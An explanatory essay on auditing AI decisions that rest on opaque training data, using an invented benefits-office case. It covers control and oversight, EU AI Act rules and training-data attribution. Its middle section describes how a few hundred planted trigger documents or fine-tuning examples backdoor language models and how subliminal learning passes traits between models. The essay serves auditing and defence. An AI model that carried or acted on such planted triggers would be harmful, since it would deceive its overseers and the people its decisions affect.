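# Monitoring AI decisions that rest on opaque or changing data, and the limits of real-time human oversight

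## What is an AI decision based on, and what does it mean to monitor it?

Organisations use artificial intelligence to recommend or make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, how much credit to extend, or whether to pay a benefit. Monitoring such a system means watching it in use for errors or changes. It is part of a wider effort to find out what a particular decision was based on, and to stop or correct bad decisions. This is manageable with an ordinary rule-based program, because people can read the rules it follows. Large language models, which generate text by predicting it one piece at a time, have no such written rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview, an introduction to the EU's main law on AI, acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and that this can make it hard to tell whether an applicant for a public benefit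 was treated unfairly.

The basis of an output is whatever led to it: the data used to train the model, any documents the system fetched, the instructions it ran under, and the computation that turned these into an answer. An auditor can read some of this directly but can hardly read other parts, and some of it may no longer exist by the time of the audit.

### How training shapes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers give the model text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a slightly higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the goal is to find weights $\theta$ that maximise the sum of $\log p_\theta(x_t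 \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over all positions $t$. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) estimates that this procedure is repeated across hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Developers scrape this text from books, code repositories and web pages.

A model fresh from pre-training can continue almost any text fluently, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, continuing the same kind of training on a much smaller set of examples that each pair a request with a good reply. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of examples at thousands to millions. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is graded on them. The grade may come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic test, such as whether code runs correctly.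 Training shifts the weights towards answers that earn a high grade, however the model arrived at them. As *Who Put the I in AI?* stresses, nobody checks the model's internal states during these later stages.

According to *Controllable AI* (2026), a model acquires most of its general capabilities in pre-training, while fine-tuning on examples mostly shapes how it responds. The fine-tuning examples are the part of the training data small enough for people to read, and people wrote or chose many of them. If the paper is right, though, these examples contribute less to what the model can do than pre-training does, which is a problem for auditors. They can still matter a great deal to a single decision. A few thousand examples of refused claims, for instance, might well teach a model to refuse claims.

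*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications on where language models' data comes from, points out that a model's weights hold what it learned from its training data in mathematical form, with no link back to the sources. The finished model therefore contains no collection of documents that anyone could search.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

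Researchers often describe pre-training as "unsupervised" (or "self-supervised"), meaning that the data doesn't need labels, such as "cat" on a photograph or "pay" on a benefit claim. Pre-training text needs no labels because the next word in the passage serves as the right answer. The term "unsupervised" misleads outsiders because in everyday speech it suggests that no person checked the data.

Whether data has labels is a separate question from whether a person has checked it. A publisher could pre-train a small model on an unlabelled encyclopaedia whose editors had checked every line, and a web shop could gather ten million labels from customers' clicks without anyone looking at them. The data used for large language models usually has neither labels nor human checking. FineWeb, a public collection of web text that Hohensinner and colleagues give as an example, contains as many as 15 trillion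 tokens, which would take a person roughly 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Some researchers propose using language models to filter and annotate the data instead, but Hohensinner and colleagues warn that this brings in a system whose own data sources may be undisclosed. "Unsupervised data" is therefore data that developers use without human labels and often without any person having checked it, and the lack of checking is what should worry an auditor.

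### What the model receives when someone asks

Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish training data, which changes a model's weights, from input at the time of use, such as a question, which doesn't. That input can still determine the model's answer.

Part of the model's input is a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the system, which the software places ahead of each question. Another part may come from retrieval, which means fetching documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model along with it. In a common design, software cuts the documents into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content, and stores these lists in an index. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the input. Some systems also have a stored memory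 of notes from earlier conversations or cases, which the software inserts later. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, notes that an organisation can add filters and human review.

Anyone can open a document that an AI system has retrieved and read it, but it can be impossible to tell why the system chose that document over others, because the retriever may itself be a trained model. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes REALM, a system from 2020 whose designers trained the retriever without labels, together with the model that used its results.

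### An invented example: the benefits office

Suppose a public benefits office uses a language model to recommend whether to pay unemployment benefit claims. For each claim, the software sends the model the claim form, a page of instructions and a few passages that a search finds in the office's guidance documents. The model returns "pay" or "refuse" with a one-line reason, and a caseworker makes the decision. The office re-indexes its guidance every night so that the search covers new rules by morning. On the first of each month, the supplier fine-tunes the model on cases where a caseworker overruled its recommendation.

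On 10 March the model recommends refusing a claim on the grounds that the claimant left their last job voluntarily. The caseworker agrees, and the office refuses the claim. The claimant appeals, and an auditor opens the file on 12 May.

By then the supplier has updated the model twice. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) surveys methods for this kind of continual learning at every stage of training, so a supplier can resume pre-training, fine-tuning or the adjustment to human preferences long after release. The EU AI Act allows for this in *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), which defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Unless the supplier kept a copy of the March weights, nobody can run the claim through the same model again. The case also produced no correction, because the caseworker accepted the recommendation. If the refusal was a mistake, the monthly updates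 contain nothing that would put it right.

The office has also rebuilt its index 63 times. If someone edited the guidance on voluntary resignation in April, the system now retrieves different passages for the same question, and it would do so even if the model had stayed the same. Hohensinner and colleagues observe that the sources of training data change and that earlier versions may become inaccessible, which is also true of a guidance folder.

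The instructions and any stored memory can also change. A manager who adds one sentence about resignations to the instructions changes how the AI treats every later claim, without retraining it and perhaps without announcing the change.

### Logs, explanations, monitoring and human oversight

A log is a record of events made as they happen and read later. The office's software might record the model's version number, the retrieved passages it sent to the model, and the model's answer. Someone has to choose what to record before the decision, because if the software doesn't save the passages at the time, nobody can add them to the log later.

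An explanation is an account of why the system produced its output. The model's one-line reason arrives with the recommendation, so the caseworker can read it before deciding. A post-hoc explanation comes after the decision, for instance when an analyst tests the model to see what would have changed its answer. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish explainability, the active production of reasons that people can understand, from interpretability, the degree to which people can understand a model's internals directly. A system can produce plenty of understandable reasons while its internals remain very hard to understand.

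Monitoring concerns the running system more than the single case. For example, someone at the office might notice that refusals have risen by a third since the last update. Monitoring usually comes too late to help an individual claimant, because a pattern only appears after a number of decisions.

Human oversight, in the broad sense, is people's ability to understand, check, stop or reverse what a system does. They can exercise it at any point. The office's managers can test the model before they adopt it, the caseworker can reject a recommendation, and an appeal panel can overturn the refusal. Of these, only the caseworker acts in real time, meaning early enough to change the outcome of this claim before it takes effect.

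These are easy to confuse. A complete log could prove that on 10 March the model received the passage on voluntary resignation, without showing whether the passage affected the decision. A rise in refusals is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't identify which claims the office should have paid.

### Control and oversight

Much policy writing treats "oversight" and "control" as the same thing. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that this hides whether anyone can prevent a failure. They sort measures by time (before, during or after operation) and by level (technical, organisational or governance). They use "control" for measures that act on the operation itself, before or during it, and "oversight" for measures that act at the level of governance, after the fact, or both. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight often serves to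 detect them, remedy them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one.

In the benefits office, a software rule that blocks any refusal when the file is incomplete is control, and so is a caseworker with the time and authority to reject a recommendation. A quarterly review of refused claims and the right of appeal are oversight. Manheim and Homewood also class logging as oversight, as part of review after the fact. They add that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs control as well. For example, an alarm about a jump in refusals can protect claimants only if someone can then suspend the system.

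The line between control and oversight is less firm than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which people watch a system in real time and step in, which looks much like control. They give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector. The inspector oversees the system from outside if it is defined as the machines alone, but if it also includes the inspector, the inspection is part of how the system controls its output. They accept that the choice belongs to management, but they want managers to state it because it affects how people run the system. Their argument is conceptual and rests on a review of earlier literature, so it can't show how often either kind of measure works. But it does supply a test for any safeguard, which is whether the person or mechanism could have changed the outcome before it took effect. A caseworker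 who in practice only ticks a box fails that test, regardless of the written procedure.

After-the-fact oversight is still useful where an organisation can undo the damage. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which sometimes catch a fraud late and reverse the transaction. The benefits office could likewise pay the claimant in arrears, though that wouldn't undo an eviction in April. Both remedies depend on somebody recognising the error. A second review can help when reviewers miss an error because they are fallible, but Manheim and Homewood argue that further review doesn't help when reviewers lack the understanding needed to spot that type of failure. An auditor who can't establish what the refusal was based on may lack that understanding.

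### The EU's high-risk category

European law would class the office's system as high-risk. The AI Act applies that term to stand-alone systems for the sensitive uses listed in *Annex III*, such as recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public assistance. It also covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or is itself such a product. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance includes a near match for the invented office: a system that analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. *Recital 58* of the Act justifies the classification on the grounds that people who apply for such benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority. High-risk systems must, among other things, keep logs and allow for human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*,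 dated 8 July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A system already in service on the date that applies to it comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office whose model changes every month will want legal advice on which changes count as significant.

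### What the auditor would want to know

Back in the benefits office, the auditor with the refused claim might start from questions like these:

- Which version of the model produced the recommendation on 10 March, and does a copy of it still exist?
- What exactly did the software send it, including the instructions and any stored memory as they stood that day?
- Which guidance passages did the search return? Did the guidance contain an exception, say for people who resign to care for a relative, that the search failed to find?
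- Which caseworkers' corrections had gone into the March version, and had anyone checked them?
- Did something in the pre-training data incline the model to treat a resignation as voluntary?
- Is the one-line reason faithful, or would the model have recommended refusal even if the claimant had lost the job through redundancy?
- What did the caseworker see, how long did they spend on it, and how often do they overrule the model?
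- Have refusals of this kind become more common since an update or a change in the guidance?

Some of these questions can be answered from saved records, if the office or its supplier kept them. The question about redundancy is counterfactual, so the auditor can test it only by running the claim again with that one detail changed, ideally on the March model with the March index. No file contains the answer to the question about pre-training, even if the supplier saved everything, so someone would have to estimate it from a body of text that nobody has read.

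## Why is it hard to inspect the data a model learned from?

An auditor who wants to know whether something in the pre-training data made the model more likely to refuse the claim could ask to read that data. Most commercial suppliers would say no, but reading the data is impractical even when the developer agrees.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo 2 language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version was trained on about 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The average document is roughly 1,100 words long, so a person could only skim it in a minute. Even at that pace, skimming them all would take about 6,000 years, working day and night. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used only about 1.7 million documents, which a team of sixteen could skim in a year.

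### What a random sample can find

The auditor could instead read a random sample, which works well for common problems. If one document in a hundred gave outdated benefit rules, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and the chance of drawing none would be below 1 in 20,000.

Rare documents are much harder to catch. Suppose that 250 of OLMo 2's documents are harmful and the auditor draws one million at random. If the collection has $N$ documents, $k$ of them harmful, and the sample has $n$, each harmful document escapes the sample with probability $1 - n/N$. The chance of catching at least one is then about

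$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1 \text{ million}}{3{,}164 \text{ million}}\right)^{250} \approx 0.08.$$

An auditor who spent a minute on each of a million documents would need about nine years of full-time work, and would have an 8% chance of seeing even one of the 250. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 38 million documents, or 350 years of work. An auditor who finds nothing harmful in a million documents can state with 95% confidence only that the whole collection contains fewer than about 9,500 harmful ones. These figures hold only if the auditor would recognise a harmful document on sight.

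Software can search the whole collection. Liu and colleagues built a tool that finds exact matches between a model's answer and OLMo 2's training text in under five seconds on average. The tool is very useful to someone who already suspects a particular phrase, but it doesn't help find harmful text that nobody has thought to look for. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. Training data attribution tries to estimate that causal effect.

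### Could 250 documents matter?

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many planted documents it takes to give a model a hidden behaviour. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. This experiment used a fixed number of documents instead.

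Each planted document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns from such documents should produce gibberish when the trigger appears and behave normally otherwise. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

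Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team planted examples that taught a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. The number of planted examples largely determined whether this worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A supplier who fine-tunes on caseworkers' corrections therefore can't count on a large number of genuine corrections to stop a few malicious ones from working.

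This result doesn't establish that any 250 bad web pages could decide a benefit claim. The planted behaviour was simple and depended on a trigger that the clean text presumably never contained, so nothing in that text counteracted it. Ordinary misinformation about resignations can be counteracted, because the model also learns from correct accounts of the same rule. Souly and colleagues didn't test that kind of misinformation, or whether the planted behaviour survives realistic fine-tuning. They did find that further training on clean text weakened a related attack. Their largest dataset, at 260 billion tokens, was about one-eighteenth the size of OLMo 2's.

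Work from 2026 hasn't settled how the risk of data poisoning changes as models grow. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers shifted models' preferences with planted online discussions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while models ten to twenty times larger kept under 15%. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that attacks planting a fixed string succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These results don't strictly conflict, since a mild preference and a memorised string may well fade at different rates.

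Anthropic argues in its account of the 250-document study that attackers struggle less with the number of documents than with getting chosen text into the training data at all. It adds that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. The sampling arithmetic reduces that advantage unless an automatic filter can pick out the planted text. A filter could probably catch long runs of gibberish, but fluent, subtly slanted prose would be harder to detect.

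### What developers disclose

Auditors can't sample the training data of most models because the developers keep it secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the December 2025 edition of a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their main models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall in the average may reflect a harder test, because the researchers had changed many of the indicators, but some companies did stop publishing information they had previously released.

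A model that anyone can download doesn't necessarily come with its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release their models' weights but averaged only 30 on the index.

Even a company with full marks on training data might not answer the auditor's question. For each way of acquiring data, such as public datasets or licensing, the index requires companies to disclose the five largest sources by volume, so a website that supplied 250 documents would not be listed. Two other indicators are closer to what an auditor needs. They cover whether any third party has direct access to the data and whether the developer describes it well enough for an outsider to rebuild it.

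Article 53 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They do so on a standard form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must give, among other things, the types of data, their overall size, and links to earlier versions of the summary. Those links could help an auditor in May who is examining a model from March.

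The benefits office's model may not have a summary yet. According to the Spanish government's open-data site datos.gob.es (2025), the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but the powers belong to the Commission and not to an auditor at a benefits office. According to the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

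California has required public summaries since January 2026, but the early ones give little detail. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, gives the example of OpenAI's summary, which lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data (text that AI models wrote), and data from human labellers and users. The same description would fit many models. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. Developers have reasons to reveal as little as they can. Copyright holders may sue them, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. xAI argues that even California's summaries would give away trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company, and its appeal was still undecided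 on 28 November 2026.

Orr doubts that longer lists would fix this, because a list of contents doesn't show why a developer chose them. For instance, outsiders don't know which pages developers' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, are set to fetch first. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. That would matter to the benefits office, since older official pages may state outdated rules. Still, a full list would help an auditor check for a particular document much more than a summary would.

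The synthetic data on OpenAI's list makes inspection even harder. Hohensinner and colleagues note that when one model learns from another's output, this adds a second layer of uncertainty about sources. Text written by a model can also influence the model trained on it in ways that a careful reader would miss, even with full access to the text.

### Influence that a reader can't see

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the original experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Cloud's team instructed a model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the "student", on the numbers and asked it for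 its favourite animal. Students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teachers fine-tuned to behave harmfully also passed on that behaviour, even after a filter had removed numbers with negative associations.

It seems odd that a list of numbers could carry a fondness for owls. Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that a small change $\Delta_T$ to the teacher's weights gives it a trait. The change slightly shifts everything the teacher produces, including its numbers. The size of the shift is about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. Now the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher. If training minimises the squared difference between their outputs, the student's weights change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J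 \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards it whenever the outputs differ at all. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the outputs are about. This is a simplified version of a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved. It needs the shared starting point, because a student with different weights would have a different $J$. It also concerns a teacher with altered weights, whereas the owl-loving teacher only had an instruction, so it explains that experiment somewhat loosely.

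Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found more evidence that the signal has little to do with meaning. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. Noise should have weakened the effect if the numbers carried hidden associations, such as a cat-loving model favouring nines because cats have nine lives. The trait seems instead to pass through accidental quirks that the two copies share.

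Few people would train a benefits model on numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. The students, copies of the same model (GPT-4.1 nano), trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases. As a control, other students trained on paraphrases by a teacher that had not been told to love an animal.

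Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control students. The gap was 11.1 points for eagles, only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, though an auditor who read that training data would probably expect it to fall.

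Gisler and colleagues tested one small model and one harmless kind of trait, and no person checked whether the paraphrases were faithful. They can't fully rule out slight differences in meaning that both the filters and the judging model missed.

### When the effect fails

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Most of the evidence comes from teachers and students that are copies of the same model, and results across different models are mixed. Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling the numbers in the training data destroys the signal. According to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, two research groups found that the trait disappears when the student's standing instructions differ between training and testing. The effect also varies a lot by trait. When Egan and colleagues used news summaries as the training data, a love of whales came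 through at close to 100%, but a love of giraffes didn't come through at all.

Some fears about training on chatbot text therefore seem exaggerated. Unrelated chatbots have presumably added a lot of text to the web, but few of them share starting weights with the model that later learns from it. The risk is greater when a developer uses a model's own output to train its successor or a copy.

A student can also acquire a slightly different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities or animals and measured how the students' preferences shifted across all the options. In 678 of 900 cases, the student's preference for some other option increased more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could push its student further towards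 green. Testing the student only for the teacher's exact trait would understate how much its preferences had shifted.

### Looking at the weights instead

If the influence isn't visible in the text, an auditor might look for it in what the text does to a model. Egan and colleagues published a method for this in October 2026. Earlier defences required the auditor to know which trait to look for, and theirs doesn't. It relies on the idea that a teacher's trait should leave much the same mark on every student, whatever the task, while the skills that students learn differ from task to task. The procedure runs as follows:

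1. Have the suspect teacher generate datasets for several unrelated tasks, such as continuing lists of names or summarising news.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset, and record how its weights changed.
3. Compute the average change $\bar\Delta$ and a matrix $S$ that captures how much the changes vary between tasks.
4. Calculate $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, which plays down whatever varies and keeps what all the changes have in common.

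The result is a direction in the space of possible weights, and exaggerating a model's change along that direction reveals the trait. In the experiments, models began to mention the teacher's favourite animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Removing the direction eliminated the preference with almost no loss of skill at the task.

The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on one model with seven billion parameters, and only with animal preferences that the teacher had in every task. They leave open whether it would find a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, like the one in the 250-document study. The method also requires the base model's weights and several datasets from the same teacher. The supplier may have these, but the benefits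 office almost certainly doesn't.

Hadley and Gultepe looked for a signal that an auditor could check before training. They calculated how the training data would push the student's weights, and found that this push correlated with the teacher's bias. But the signal worked only for teachers they had biased by directly altering the model's internal activity, and a developer is more likely to bias a teacher through its instructions or training.

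### Recording sources and testing the generator

Gisler and colleagues suggest a simpler response: track where the data came from and test the model that generated it. A list of numbers may show no sign of a preference for owls, but the teacher model that wrote it will readily answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. Developers would need to record which model wrote each synthetic document, including its version and the instructions it was given. An auditor could then test that model instead of reading the millions of documents it may have written.

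Gisler and colleagues say only that this "may still be effective", and they didn't try it. The auditor would have to ask about the right trait, and Zhao and Zhong's results suggest asking about related traits too. A teacher model with a hidden trigger could pass every test that didn't include the trigger. For text scraped from the web, there may be nobody who knows whether a model wrote it, or which model did.

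It is more realistic to expect a supplier to keep records for the small, recent datasets it puts together itself. Suppose the benefits office's supplier had too few corrections from caseworkers in February and used the current model to write a few thousand more practice cases. The next version would learn from a near-copy of itself, the situation in which subliminal learning works best. Someone could read every practice case and find nothing wrong. The auditor would do better to ask which version wrote the cases, and then give that version some test claims from people who had resigned. If the supplier kept neither a record nor a copy of the model, the auditor would have only the text to examine.

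## Can an output be traced to the training data behind it?

Suppose the supplier of the benefits office's model gives the auditor the March weights and every document the model learned from. The auditor searches the documents and finds a forum post saying that people who resign can't claim benefits. The post supports the model's recommendation, but the model may have learned the same thing from thousands of other pages, so training it without the post might not have changed the recommendation.

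*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses "contributive attribution" for tracing how training data shaped a model's behaviour, and "corroborative attribution" for finding sources that support an output. Resemblance is a weaker link than either, because a page can share an output's topic and wording without supporting or causing it. Data can also cause an output without resembling it, as in subliminal learning, where a model picked up another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the other model had generated.

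Training data attribution, as used here, means identifying which training data contributed to an output. Many tests of it instead check whether a document supports the output, because a person can judge whether a document states a fact by reading it, but can't judge its influence that way.

### The leave-one-out question

The usual definition of contribution is leave-one-out: how would the output have changed if the developer had trained the model without this one example? To make that precise, let $L(\theta, z)$ be the loss, a number that says how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts an example $z$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the weights with the lowest average loss,

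$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, z_i).$$

Let $\theta_{-z}$ be the weights that training would have produced without $z$. For a query $z'$, such as the claim together with the answer "refuse", the leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

$$L(\theta_{-z}, z') - L(\theta^*, z').$$

If this is positive, training without $z$ would have made "refuse" less likely, so $z$ contributed to the refusal. Calculating it for every document in OLMo 2's training data would take about 3.2 billion training runs.

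Influence functions estimate the effect from the one model that exists. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula roughly as follows:

1. Instead of deleting $z$, change how much it counts. Add $\varepsilon L(\theta, z)$ to the average loss and call the new best weights $\theta_\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original model, and $\varepsilon = -1/n$ deletes $z$.
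2. At a minimum the slope is zero, so $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon, z_i) + \varepsilon \nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon, z) = 0$. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$. The result is $H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(\theta^*, z) = 0$, and therefore $\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average loss and describes how sharply it curves in each direction.
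4. By the chain rule, the loss on the query changes at the rate $-\nabla L(\theta^*, z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$.
5. Deleting $z$ means moving $\varepsilon$ from 0 to $-1/n$, so multiply by $-1/n$:

$$L(\theta_{-z}, z') - L(\theta^*, z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\theta^*, z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta^*, z).$$

A document scores high if training on it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the output more likely, after a correction for curvature.

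For example, a model might have a single weight $\theta$, which it uses as its prediction for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss for a number $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is then $4 - 10 = -6$ and the Hessian is 1, so $\theta$ changes at the rate $+6$ as $\varepsilon$ grows. Multiplying by $-1/4$ gives an estimated shift of $-1.5$ from removing the 10. The actual shift is $-2$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

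The estimate is too small because it treats the curvature as fixed, when the curvature is lower with three numbers than with four. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true shift, so the error would be negligible with a million numbers. In large networks, the serious errors have other causes.

### Assumptions that large networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there, but neither usually holds for a neural network. Developers rarely train a large model until it stops improving, and its loss may be flat or even curve downwards in some directions, which makes $H^{-1}$ undefined or misleading. Standard repairs make the matrix usable, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the repaired formula no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect.

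Randomness in training, such as the order of the examples, makes leave-one-out effects hard to measure. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, and that difference can easily exceed the effect of one document. Leave-one-out scores can also miss the combined effect of a group of documents. If fifty pages state the same rule about resignations, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each page scores near zero even though the model learned the rule from the fifty together.

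Some newer methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't need a true minimum. But in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the formulas in these methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers almost always train with AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight and carries over momentum from earlier steps. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. For a GPT-2 model, a small language model from 2019, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation with the true effect from 0.37 to 0.73 at one setting. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model at the highest learning rate they tried, it raised the correlation from 0.16 to only 0.28.

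The remaining error grew with the size of the training steps and with the number of steps after the example. This suggests that something a model learned early in pre-training would be hard to trace.

### Making the calculation feasible

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, and each document has a gradient of 8 billion numbers. Nobody can store or invert such a matrix, so every practical method approximates it.

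EK-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately, by combining two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 32 million between them. Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the combination. Another pass over the data then corrects the scale of the approximation along its main directions.

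That deals with the Hessian but leaves the gradients very large. Researchers who applied EK-FAC to large language models scored only a small part of the training data, according to Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. This team, at Google DeepMind, built a method called TrackStar that could score all 365 million passages behind an 8-billion-parameter model:

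1. Compute the gradient for each passage, and scale it down for weights whose gradients are habitually large.
2. Multiply the gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to 65,536 numbers, and store the result. Compression of this kind roughly preserves how similar two gradients are.
3. Apply a small approximation of the curvature. Part of it comes from the queries themselves, so that wording common to all of them counts for less.
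4. Scale every result to the same length. Without this, long and irrelevant passages tend to come out on top because their gradients are large.
5. Treat the model's output in the same way, and rank the passages by how closely their numbers line up with it.

The stored index takes up 87 terabytes, but the developer computes it once and can reuse it for every later question. At the same size per document, an index for OLMo 2 would need roughly 750 terabytes.

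Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as which country a particular college is in. They compared it with BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

They also measured influence by giving the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it less than TrackStar's choices did. An extra step at the end of training differs from leaving a passage out from the start, but the result is good evidence that the text that best supports an answer is often not the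 text that most affects it.

Some of the influential passages look odd. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may well have guessed the city from the name. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and video games. Chang and colleagues attribute that result to noise. An auditor who saw only the ranking would struggle to tell a strange but real influence from a mistake.

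### OLMoTrace

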